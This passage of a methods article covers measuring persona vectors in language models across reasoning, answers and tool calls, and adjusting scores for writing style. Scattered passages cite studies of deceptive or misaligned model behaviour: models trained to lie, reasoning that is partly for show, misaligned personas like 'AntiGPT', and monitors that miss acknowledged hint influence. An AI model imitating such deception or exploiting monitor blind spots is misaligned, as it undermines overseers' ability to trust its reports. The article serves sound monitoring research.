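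The gap between channels probably has to be measured for each model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared reasoning and answers in five models, using a token-level measure that it links to the model's confidence. Answers scored higher than reasoning in every model, but the gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.199. As with speaker roles, each channel therefore needs its own baseline, which can come from the default persona's responses to neutral questions.

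No published study appears to have scored one persona vector separately in reasoning, final answers and tool calls, so the case for keeping the channels apart rests on related probes. The closest comparison is a steering experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*. They built axes for 20 behavioural patterns, such as being organised or taking financial risks. They derived one version of each axis from rationales explaining why an option was attractive, and the other from final responses. Steering with the response version more often brought in unrelated traits, such as dismissiveness and low engagement, which suggests that answer text adds more output style to a vector. However, they constructed the rationales for the experiment, so these texts may not resemble a model's own reasoning.

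### Persona vectors along a reasoning trace

Scores also vary within the reasoning channel. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models and one ordinary chat model answer multiple-choice questions, and projected every token of each response onto eight persona vectors. Each persona represents a stage of problem solving. For example, the "interpreter" restates the question, the "explorer" tries out alternatives and the "arbiter" commits to an answer. On average, the interpreter vector dominated at the start of a response and the arbiter vector at the end, with the explorer and solver active in the middle.

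These personas are closer to activities than to characters. The prompts for the planner were "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The results suggest that a persona-vector score depends on what the model is doing at that point, but with prompts like these, they don't show that a trait such as cruelty rises and falls during reasoning. It therefore makes sense to compare two traces at matching stages, since token 500 might be in the middle of the working in one and in the conclusion in the other.

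Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether the vectors matched the text. A language model labelled each paragraph with one persona, and the researchers ranked the eight vectors by their average score on the paragraph. Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the labelled persona always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The vectors scored between 0.35 and 0.54, compared with 0.34 for random rankings. Ranking the personas by how often each label occurred, without using the activations, scored between 0.49 and 0.59 and beat the vectors in two of the four models.

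For reasoning models, the vectors came only from text written after the reasoning. This may have contributed to the weak match but is unlikely to be the main reason, because the worst result, 0.35, came from the chat model, which has no separate reasoning. The vectors were also not clearly better than random directions at predicting whether the final answer would be correct. Researchers should therefore project a trace onto some random directions before interpreting a persona score that changes along it. If those projections change just as much, the change in the persona score is weak evidence about persona.

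### Averages and single tokens

A researcher can summarise a channel in one number by averaging over its tokens or by using only the last one. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in seven reasoning models, using probes that predicted from the prompt and reasoning whether the final response would be harmful. The average AUROC was 91.3% when the probe averaged over tokens and 72.0% when it used the last token. The last-token probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next.

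Some of the last-token readout's disadvantage came from the probes' training data. The overall figures include probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained on templates or on bare messages. For probes trained on the models' own reasoning, the last-token readout averaged about 85% and the mean readout about 95%, half the overall gap. The mean readout still scored higher in every model.

However, the mean score over a long trace can hide a brief change. If the score rises by 1 for the last 100 of 2,000 reasoning tokens, the mean rises by only 0.05. Separate averages for the beginning, middle and end would show such a change. The beginning matters too, at least in some models. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studied models that reason in a few internal vectors instead of words, and found that signs of misaligned reasoning could be strongest early on and fade as the model settled on a harmless output.

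Chrabąszcz and colleagues got their best overall result, 92.5%, from max pooling, which keeps the largest value that each learned feature reaches. Taking the maximum of a persona score would be riskier when the channels differ in length. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but a longer trace will still tend to have a higher maximum.

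### The word about to be written

A probe can also respond to the word the model is about to write rather than to a lasting state. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations during reasoning, and treated high early confidence as a sign that the rest of the reasoning was partly for show. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, pointed out that a model often names an answer while reasoning, and that its activations must carry information about that name just before it appears.

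They tested this with synthetic puzzles that had several possible answers. The models wrote out their reasoning as ordinary text, and the analysis covered only puzzles that they solved. In each solution, Han and colleagues found the first wrong candidate that the model mentioned before it had named the right one. At the token just before that mention, they trained the same kind of probe twice, once to identify the candidate about to appear and once to identify the final answer:

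| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

After subtracting chance, Qwen's probe scored about 70 percentage points higher on the next candidate than on the final answer. Timing mattered just as much in the conclusion, where the model wrote the answer. A probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time (about chance) sixteen tokens before it appeared, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. The next candidate was already readable at layer 20 of 32, so the effect wasn't limited to the last layer.

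In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-20 activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The most easily decoded signal therefore had little apparent effect on the model's final answer.

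The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions with thinking switched on. Probes predicted the final answer 62.8 percentage points above baseline, but the next option to be mentioned only 23.0 points above it. They could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, probe and token positions all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. The results show that researchers need to test either interpretation rather than assume it.

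The same problem could affect a persona score. A model's reasoning might include the sentence "I could call him an idiot, but that would be cruel." The hostility score might jump just before "idiot", although the character decides against the insult. Averaging the scores might not help. If each activation mainly reflects the next word, the average mainly reflects the response's vocabulary. A better check is to compare hostile and friendly responses only at tokens just before neutral words, such as "the" or "because". If the scores still differ there, the immediate next word can't explain the difference.

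### Labels that never disagree

Sometimes the training data make it impossible to tell what a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a system prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should report the true bit when an ally asks for it and the opposite when a rival asks. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on examples with allies could be tracking either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

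The two interpretations make opposite predictions for rivals. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs, so it ranked nearly every case backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth, although the first probe's result alone could suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

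A probe might also detect the next token instead of the answer called for, since the two are identical when the model replies with the digit itself. Jayabahu therefore had the model reply in a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and changed the letters in every trial, so a probe couldn't get the right answer just by detecting which letter came next.

The mixed training set was about twice as large as the ally-only one, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The ally-trained probe didn't always fail, and its AUROC was 0.969 in a Mistral model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

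In the training data for persona vectors, disposition and wording vary together. They can differ in a reasoning model, which might plan coldly and then reply warmly. Separating them would require training examples where they differ, such as a blunt reply that gives real help and a gracious one that withholds it.

Jayabahu also found that retraining the probe for each condition can make it less reliable. Across 14 system prompts for the same Llama model, probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. A comparison of channels should likewise use the same persona vector throughout and change only the baseline. A researcher who also builds a vector from reasoning text should score both channels with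 both vectors.

### Whether a shift appears in both channels

With these choices made, persona and channel can be crossed like persona and style. Suppose that the chatbot in the earlier invented example is a reasoning model, and that its customer makes the system prompt colder:

| | Reasoning | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old prompt | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| New prompt | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The score falls by 0.8 in the answers but only by 0.1 in the reasoning. The model may have changed how it addresses customers while its disposition stayed much the same, or the vector, which was built from answers, may hardly respond to persona in reasoning text. To tell these apart, the researcher can measure a persona change known to affect both channels, for instance by telling the model to think and speak as a cold character. If that lowers the answer score by 1.0 and the reasoning score by 0.3, a persona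 change that lowers the answer score by 0.8 should lower the reasoning score by about 0.24. The observed drop of 0.1 is less than half of that, which favours a change in how the model addresses customers, provided the noise is small enough.

A shift in both channels would be better evidence of a persona change, but the channels aren't independent, because the model writes its answer after reading its own reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a large effect of reasoning on behaviour in a Qwen model fine-tuned on data that was 75% harmful. The drift in a measure of self-interest was 23 percentage points when the model answered without reasoning, 5 points when it first wrote 256 tokens of its own reasoning, and 15 points when meaningless filler replaced the reasoning. The filler's effect was statistically clear in only one of four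 comparisons, but the model's own reasoning clearly reduced the drift more than filler did. A researcher can test whether reasoning influences the answers by giving the model the same reasoning text in both conditions and scoring only the answers it then writes.

Studies of text show that a model's reasoning and final answer can differ within a single response. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor limited to final answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that versions of OpenAI's o3-mini trained to give incorrect advice sometimes called themselves another character, such as "AntiGPT", in their reasoning.

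A persona vector's effect can also differ between channels. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audited 53 traits in two open models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector, so Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a less restricted version and added it to the original. The average evil rating rose to 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. That is close to the largest spread possible for that average, so most responses were probably either very evil or hardly evil at all. In the remaining refusals, they found that the model's chain of thought had identified a move towards harmful content and the model had then stopped pursuing it.

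They don't report how often this happened, and they didn't run a control with random vectors of the same length. Still, the case shows a limitation of the score. Because they added the vector at every token, the score at that layer rises equally whether the response complies or refuses. A high average there would therefore not show whether the model had acted on the trait, but the reasoning text did.

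Tool calls are harder to score because they are short and mostly fixed syntax, so a persona has little effect on the wording. It is more likely to affect which tool the model chooses and what it asks the tool to do, and a researcher can record those choices directly. The average should exclude the tool's results, since the model only reads them. In a small experiment on one conversation, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) found that Assistant Axis scores on the user's tokens were largely independent of the persona in the model's own replies. The same may well be true of scores on the text of a web page that a search tool returns.

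## Adjusting scores for measured style

Crossing styles or swapping tags requires running the model again. A researcher who has only replies and their scores, such as a month of logs from before and after an update, can instead measure how the two sets of replies differ in style, estimate how the score changes with style, and subtract the part of the score difference that style predicts. This method, which statisticians call residualisation, is easy, but it can remove a real persona change as readily as a spurious one.

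### The regression

Let $s_i$ be the persona score of reply $i$, let $D_i$ be 0 before the update and 1 after it, and let $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ik}$ be measurements of the reply's style. The regression is

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta D_i + \gamma_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \gamma_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

Each slope $\gamma_j$ is the change in score that goes with one more unit of style feature $j$ among replies from the same condition, with the other features held fixed. The coefficient $\beta$ is the shift between conditions that the style features don't account for. In practice:

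1. Choose the style features before looking at the scores. A program can count most of them: the logarithm of the word count for length, the share of lines that are bullets or headings for layout, contractions per hundred words for register, and the frequency of "I" and "you".
2. Estimate the slopes. One way is to fit the regression above to replies from both conditions. Another is to use separate reference data, such as replies that the unchanged model wrote when told to be longer, plainer or more formal.
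3. For each reply, multiply each slope by how far the feature lies from a common reference value, and subtract the total from the score.
4. Compare the average adjusted scores, with standard errors clustered by prompt.

Length should be among the measured style variables even if nobody suspects it affects the scores. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe on the residual stream can roughly estimate how much output a model still has to write, and that steering along the probe's direction changes the reply's length. A persona vector could easily overlap with such a direction. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also reports that individual feature activations often correlate with surface properties of a response, most notably length.

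Clustering by question matters because replies to the same question share its subject and so aren't independent. If each condition has its own questions, with ten replies to each and a correlation of 0.3 between replies to the same question, the true standard error is about 1.9 times what the formula for independent observations gives. If both conditions use the same questions, the regression can also include an indicator for each question, which removes differences in average score between questions.

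### Where the slope comes from

In this invented example, a chatbot's average score falls from 3.0 to 1.5 after an update, while its contractions rise from 1 to 3 per hundred words. Six replies are enough to show the calculation:

| Condition | Contractions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | 3.5 |
| Before | 1 | 3.0 |
| Before | 2 | 2.5 |
| After | 2 | 2.0 |
| After | 3 | 1.5 |
| After | 4 | 1.0 |

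Within each condition, one more contraction goes with a score 0.5 lower. The rise of 2 contractions therefore predicts a fall of 1.0, which leaves 0.5 of the observed fall:

$$-1.5 - (-0.5)(3 - 1) = -0.5$$

Two of the replies, one from before the update and one from after it, have the same number of contractions, but their scores differ by 0.5.

Adjusting with a line through the two averages removes the whole change whatever the numbers are, because a line through two points always fits both. Here the slope is $-1.5/2 = -0.75$, which predicts the full fall of 1.5. Fitting one line to all six replies while ignoring the condition is less extreme but still wrong. That slope is −0.65, which leaves a fall of only 0.2. It is too steep because the later replies are more informal and also score lower for other reasons, and the fit combines both effects into the slope for contractions.

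*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives a real example of a misleading pooled relationship. It examines a score meant to find the attention heads (the parallel units within each layer's attention) behind socially biased answers. A model was asked, for instance, whether men or women were more trustworthy. Choosing a group counted as unfair, and declining or hedging counted as fair. Because declining takes more words than choosing, the score might have reflected only answer length.

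Alam asked the same 60 questions with four prompts, which called for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a detailed explanation or one short sentence. Across all the replies, the heads' score correlated with length at −0.758. Within the four prompts, the correlations were −0.679, +0.224, −0.277 and −0.025. Most of the overall correlation therefore came from differences between prompts.

Alam calls the −0.025 decisive, but the one-sentence replies averaged only ten tokens, and a gradual effect of length would hardly show over such a narrow range. The pattern across prompts is better evidence. With the other variables controlled, the score was high for the shortest replies and the longest (about 384 tokens) but low for those of about 165 tokens, a pattern that a steady effect of length can't produce.

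A single slope may also be wrong for some types of question. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, found a correlation of +0.178 between length and rated sycophancy over 1,200 responses. The correlation was +0.548 in its "authority pressure" category but −0.163 in its "egotistical validation" category, because the most sycophantic replies in the latter were short and effusive. Adjusting every reply with the same positive slope would push the latter category's scores the wrong way. Letting the slope vary by type of question avoids this if there are enough replies of each type.

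### Regressing residuals on residuals

A second way to compute $\beta$ helps explain what adjustment does. The researcher regresses the score on style, regresses the condition on style, and keeps the residuals from both. The coefficient $\beta$ is the slope from regressing the score residuals on the condition residuals.

To see why, take one style feature $x$ and measure every variable from its average, so that the intercept drops out. Least squares gives

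$$s = \beta D + \gamma x + e$$

where $e$ is uncorrelated with both $D$ and $x$ in the data. Now subtract from each term the part that $x$ predicts, and mark the remainder with a tilde. The $x$ term vanishes because $x$ predicts itself perfectly, and $e$ stays as it was because $x$ doesn't predict it at all:

$$\tilde s = \beta \tilde D + e$$

Since $\tilde D$ is $D$ minus a multiple of $x$, it is also uncorrelated with $e$, so $\beta$ is the least-squares slope of $\tilde s$ on $\tilde D$. The argument is the same with several features.

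The residuals from the six replies are:

| Condition | Contractions | Residual condition | Residual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Before | 1 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Before | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| After | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| After | 3 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| After | 4 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Every residual score is −0.5 times the residual condition, as expected. The two replies with 2 contractions have the largest residuals, so the estimate depends most on the styles that both conditions share.

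This result is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, stresses that it is a fact of linear algebra and needs no assumption about how the data arose. For the same reason, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns against taking "other things equal" too literally when interpreting a coefficient. In the example, the regression only subtracted a straight line, and nobody held style fixed.

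*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses the same kind of residuals to compute a partial correlation. A model's confidence at the first token of its answer was negatively correlated with the answer's length, but wrong answers tended to be both longer and less confident. After the study removed the linear effect of correctness from both variables, the correlation for a Llama model shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on the PopQA question set. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained.

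It is tempting to residualise only the score and then compare the conditions. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), residualising the condition is the crucial step, and residualising the score is optional. If a researcher fits the style slope to all the replies without including the condition, and then compares average residuals, the result is

$$\beta\,(1 - R^2)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the condition's variance that style predicts. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.6 and the result is $-0.5 \times 0.4 = -0.2$, the same figure that the pooled line gave. The more the two conditions differ in style, the more this shortcut understates the remaining shift.

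Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, applied a version of the shortcut to probes for two kinds of empathy in three models. Jisun used a classifier to compress a sentence embedding of each text into one surface score, regressed the probe's score on it, and compared the residuals of texts rated high and low in empathy. A substantial gap between the two groups remained in every model. Because the shortcut tends to shrink a difference in averages, this is fairly good evidence that the probes detect more than the surface score does. Aspects of style that the surface score missed could still account for some of the gap.

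The simplest way to avoid these mistakes is to run the full regression. Ding shows that regressing the residual score on the residual condition gives the same clustered standard errors as the full regression, apart from corrections for the number of variables. Regressing the raw score on the residual condition gives the right coefficient but the wrong standard errors.

### Confounders and mediators

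Whether to subtract the style effect depends on why the style changed. If the chatbot's owner gave it a new persona and, at the same time, told it to use contractions because the brand guidelines had changed, the contractions are a confounder, and the adjusted fall of 0.5 is the better estimate of the persona's effect. If the new persona is a laid-back character who naturally uses contractions, they are a mediator. The persona then caused the whole fall of 1.5, including the 1.0 that came through its writing style.

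*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes style as a likely mediator of the effect of persona prompts on apparent expertise. Prompts that gave a model an expert role made its answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, and the apparent gains in expertise were closely tied to these changes.

Adjusting for a mediator answers a narrower question, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines as the controlled direct effect. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a variable by intervention, it is

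$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid do(D=1, X=x)] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid do(D=0, X=x)]$$

This is how much the score would change if the persona changed while the style stayed at $x$. It may be useful for checking whether a persona vector detects only diction. Measuring how much a new system prompt changed the score requires the total effect, without adjusting for style that the prompt produced.

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for variables whose values come after the treatment. Read strictly, this would rule out every style feature, since the model writes its replies after receiving the persona. But *Regression and Causality* (2020) describes an exception that fits the brand-guidelines case. If an outside cause influences both the treatment and a later variable, controlling for the later variable can remove the resulting bias, as long as the treatment doesn't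 affect the outcome through that variable. The owner's rewrite is such a cause because it changed the persona and the style separately.

Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce a new bias, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) notes. Suppose a cold persona shortens replies, while painful subjects lengthen them and lower the score. Among 200-word replies, the cold ones will then mostly concern painful subjects and the default ones ordinary subjects. Holding length fixed would make coldness appear to cause a drop that came from the subject. Assigning the persona at random doesn't prevent this bias because it doesn't randomise the mediator, here length, as *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) points out. Comparing replies to the same question removes the effect of subject, but not the effects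 of causes that vary between those replies, such as whether the model happened to open with a joke.

In many real cases, some of the style change is imposed and some comes from the persona. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) considers a similar problem in economics and finds that either including or dropping such a variable is hard to justify. Without an experiment that separates the two parts, it is sensible to report the fall before and after adjustment (1.5 and 0.5 in the example) and explain what each figure would mean.

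### Persona prompts and response length

The most detailed comparison of adjusted and unadjusted persona effects comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, which measured behaviour, not activations. It took requests in which real users had assigned a model a role, such as data scientist, and created a second version of each without the role. A judge model rated both replies from 1 to 5 using the same checklists. Replies with a role were longer, so the study controlled for length in two ways. It compared only pairs in which the reply with a role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other. It also regressed the difference in rating on the difference in log length, clustering errors by instance. The results for the Qwen models, where length increased most, were:

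| Rating | All pairs | Similar-length pairs | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Procedural completeness | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Domain correctness | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The first four effects remained clearly above zero in the regression but shrank to 30–37% of their original size. The last effect, on whether a model avoids unsupported statistics, citations and the like, was no longer clearly above zero after adjustment.

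The paper says that the effects on domain correctness and consistency changed comparatively little. This holds for the similar-length pairs, but the regression removed about two thirds of both effects. The two methods should roughly agree, because the regression estimates the effect at equal lengths and the pairs are already close in length. The disagreement suggests that a straight line in log length fits these ratings poorly. Both effects also changed sign when some other judge models did the scoring, so neither method's estimates are very reliable.

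Adjusting for length hardly changed the effect of assigning a role on one outcome. Each request included constraints that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. Assigning a role multiplied the odds of satisfying a constraint by 0.124 before the adjustment and by 0.127 after it.

If length is a mediator here, as the paper assumes, the effect on unsupported specifics disappears after adjusting for length because the persona led the model to write more, which gave it more opportunities to make things up. The persona may still be harmful, since an invented citation is no better for the user in a longer answer.

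Jisun found a similar difference between two measures of the same intervention. Removing a direction for cognitive empathy from a Gemma model lowered a judge model's empathy rating, but mostly because the replies became shorter. It also lowered a separate empathy classifier's score, and that drop remained after adjusting for length. Two measures of one behaviour can therefore need different adjustments, so a slope estimated for a judge's ratings shouldn't be applied to a persona score.

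### Matching, and styles that do not overlap

Matching replies by style avoids the assumption that probe scores change linearly with style. Its main drawback is that it discards data, and the remaining pairs may be unusual. For example, if a persona normally makes replies longer, pairs of similar length may be the ones in which the persona had the least effect.

It is worth using both matching and regression. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared patient descriptions that language models wrote with and without a full psychological formulation in the prompt. It matched pairs to within 100 words and also ran a regression with log word count. For the item "Threat", the difference shrank sharply under matching, and the regression attributed 65% of it to length. The items "Strategies" and "Appraisals" still showed large differences under matching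 and kept over 90% of their effect in the regression. When the two methods agree like this, the result doesn't depend much on the straight-line relationship that the regression assumes.

A compromise is to sort replies into bands by a style measure, such as length, and compare conditions within each band. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) used five word-count bands to test whether models with a thinking phase show certain reasoning behaviours more often than comparison models only because they write more. Among models that handle both images and text, those with a thinking phase acknowledged uncertainty more often in all five bands, corrected themselves more often in four, and tested hypotheses more often in three. Banding keeps more replies than matching individual pairs, but lengths can still differ within a band.

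None of these methods works if the conditions have no styles in common. If every reply before the update had 0 or 1 contractions and every reply after it had 3 or 4, there would be no pairs to match. The regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extending each condition's line into a range where that condition has no data. A plot of each style feature by condition shows the problem.

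In Alam's original data, length alone came close to separating fair from unfair replies, with an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.996. Alam concludes that residualising length there "would remove the contrast", and instead collected the missing combinations of length and fairness by prompting for short and detailed answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests the same remedy for a benchmark that adjusts for length without checking for overlap.

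New data can't supply the missing overlap if the label's definition rules it out. In Alam's one-sentence condition, whether a reply was unfair matched whether it named a social group in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labelling rule required an unfair reply to name one. Persona data can have the same problem. The judge for the Assistant Axis screened out mentions of being an AI, so adjusting for those mentions as a style feature would remove part of what defines the persona.

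### Curved, unmeasured and badly measured style

The effect of style may level off. Adding 100 words to a 50-word reply probably changes it more than adding 100 words to a 1,050-word reply, which is why log length is a common choice. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a different curve to adjust scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a chatbot's replies with those of a baseline model. The judge tended to prefer longer replies. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the instruction and the length difference, where the length term flattens out for large differences. They then set the length term to zero to predict the result at equal lengths.

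Before adjustment, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. After adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with a ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Persona scores seldom have an outside ranking like this to check against, so a smaller response to style doesn't by itself show that the adjusted score measures persona better.

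Dubois and colleagues also applied a weak penalty to the length slope. Without it, a developer could truncate the replies that a model handled badly, and the regression would attribute the poor results to length. With the penalty, the regression attributes an ambiguous difference to the model first. The same penalty on style slopes would attribute an ambiguous shift to the condition, which is the opposite error from drawing a line through two averages, which attributes the shift to style. Researchers who use the penalty should report it, because it favours finding a persona change.

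Adjustment can't remove the effects of unmeasured style, such as sarcasm, rhythm or metaphor, but researchers can calculate how strong such an effect would have to be to explain a result. In the contractions example, an unmeasured feature with a slope of −0.25 would explain the remaining fall of 0.5 if it rose by 2 units more than the rise in contractions predicts. If metaphors per hundred words could plausibly rise that much, the remaining fall is weak evidence of a persona change.

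Adjusting for a badly measured feature leaves too much style in the score. For example, if random error makes up half of the within-condition variance in the contraction counts, the estimated slope shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.25, the adjustment removes only 0.5, and the apparent persona effect doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Repeating the measurement on a sample of replies shows how large the error is.

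A sentence embedding captures many aspects of style that word counts miss, but it also captures meaning, as in the Assistant Axis regression. Subtracting everything the embedding predicts from the scores could therefore remove a real change in disposition.

Ratings labelled "style" can have the same problem. The style category in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* includes register and consistency of voice, but also "persona embodiment", which covers the role's perspective, experience and value judgements. A researcher who averaged these ratings and subtracted their effect from a persona score would remove some of the persona change along with the style. Dropping the unreliable ratings would make this worse, because register would be more likely to be dropped than persona embodiment. Human annotators' scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.37 to 0.48 for register,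 compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for persona embodiment.

Even simple style features can partly reflect persona. A model that invents a childhood in São Paulo will use "I" more often. Jisun concedes that automated ratings can't separate added emotional register from added empathy without human evaluation. A researcher can test a style feature on replies from a factorial design. If rated formality falls whenever the persona turns cold, even though the instruction to write formally stays the same, then either the rating partly measures coldness or the cold persona writes less formally. In both cases, subtracting the rating would remove part of the persona effect.

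## Removing style directions from a persona vector

Researchers can find the directions in which a model's activations move when only the writing style changes, then remove those directions from the persona vector. The corrected vector can score new text without anyone measuring that text's style. Regression, by contrast, can adjust only for the style features that researchers have measured.

### Projecting out a style subspace

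Suppose the researcher has found $k$ style directions, such as plain-to-ornate and prose-to-bullets. Let $B$ be a matrix whose columns are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace. Orthogonal projection subtracts the part of the persona vector that lies in this subspace:

$$v' = v - BB^\top v = Pv, \qquad P = I - BB^\top$$

The result is at right angles to every style direction, so moving an activation along any of them leaves the corrected score unchanged.

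The researcher could also leave the vector alone and remove the style directions from each activation. For a linear score the result is identical, because $P$ is symmetric:

$$\langle h, Pv\rangle = h^\top P v = (Ph)^\top v = \langle Ph, v\rangle$$

Projecting the style directions out of both the persona vector and the activations gives the same dot product as projecting them out of either one, since projecting twice is the same as projecting once. Correcting only the vector takes less computation because it has to be done only once. This equivalence doesn't hold for cosine similarity, which divides by the activation's length, because projection shortens the activation. It also doesn't hold when someone edits the activations of a running model, because the later layers aren't linear.

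Take a persona vector $v = (3,4)$ and a style direction $(1,0)$. The style part of $v$ is $(3,0)$, which has 9 of the vector's 25 units of squared length, or 36%. The corrected vector is $(0,4)$. Three changes in an activation then have these effects:

| Change in the activation | Raw score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure style change, (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Change at right angles to style, (0, 2) | 8 | 8 |
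| Persona change partly along the style direction, (1.5, 2) | 12.5 | 8 |

Projection gives the correct result for the first two changes. In the third, only the persona changed, but projection still removes 4.5 points, or 36% of the effect. Like the regression adjustment, it removes style even when part of the persona's effect comes through style.

### Estimating style directions from rewrites

The rewriting method suggested earlier for measuring written style can supply the style directions. The researcher rewrites each reply in two styles, such as formal and casual, without changing its advice or its attitude to the user, then averages the differences in activation between the two versions. Each pair of styles gives one direction, and $B$ combines these directions.

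The replies should come from every persona under study, because switching to casual prose may shift a cold reply's activations differently from a warm one's. If the two personas give clearly different directions for the same contrast, $B$ can include both.

A style direction estimated from too few rewrites is noisy. Suppose the variation between replies has nine times the squared length of the true style effect. With nine rewrites, about half of the estimated direction's squared length is noise, and projecting that direction out removes only about half of the style effect from the score. With 90 rewrites, projecting it out removes about 91% of the effect.

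More rewrites won't help if the rewriting also changes the character. A model asked to make a reply formal may also make it colder. In the example above, suppose this shifts the estimated style direction from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The two directions have a cosine of 0.8, so the estimate looks reasonable, but projecting it out removes 92% of the persona vector's squared length and leaves $(-0.84, 1.12)$. The pure style change now scores −1.68 instead of 0, which reverses the sign it had before the correction. The change at right angles to style scores 2.24 instead of 8.

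Mechanical edits are the safest rewrites because a program that expands contractions or removes bullet points can't change the advice. For freer rewrites, a judge who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment can rate the trait in both versions, and the researcher can drop the pairs whose ratings differ. If the judge is a model, people should check a sample of the pairs too.

### Iterative nullspace projection

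The average difference between two styles may not capture every direction that a classifier could use to tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020) to hide protected attributes, such as gender, from linear classifiers. Applied to style, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell formal from casual replies by their activations. Its weights form a vector $w$.
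2. Remove the part of every activation along $w$, replacing $h$ with $h - w\langle w,h\rangle/\lVert w\rVert^2$. The result lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which $w$ gives a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than chance on replies held out from its training.
5. Project the persona vector away from all the directions found.

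When INLP stops, a linear classifier of the same kind can no longer detect the style in similar data, but INLP may have removed more than necessary. Each classifier uses anything that predicts the label, so if the formal examples happen to be colder, INLP will also remove some coldness.

No study in this area seems to have used INLP to remove style from a persona vector. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, used it to find persona directions so they could strengthen or weaken a persona already in the prompt. Two of their six "personas", using emoji and writing in capitals, are really styles, so the study is reasonable evidence of how INLP handles both personas and styles.

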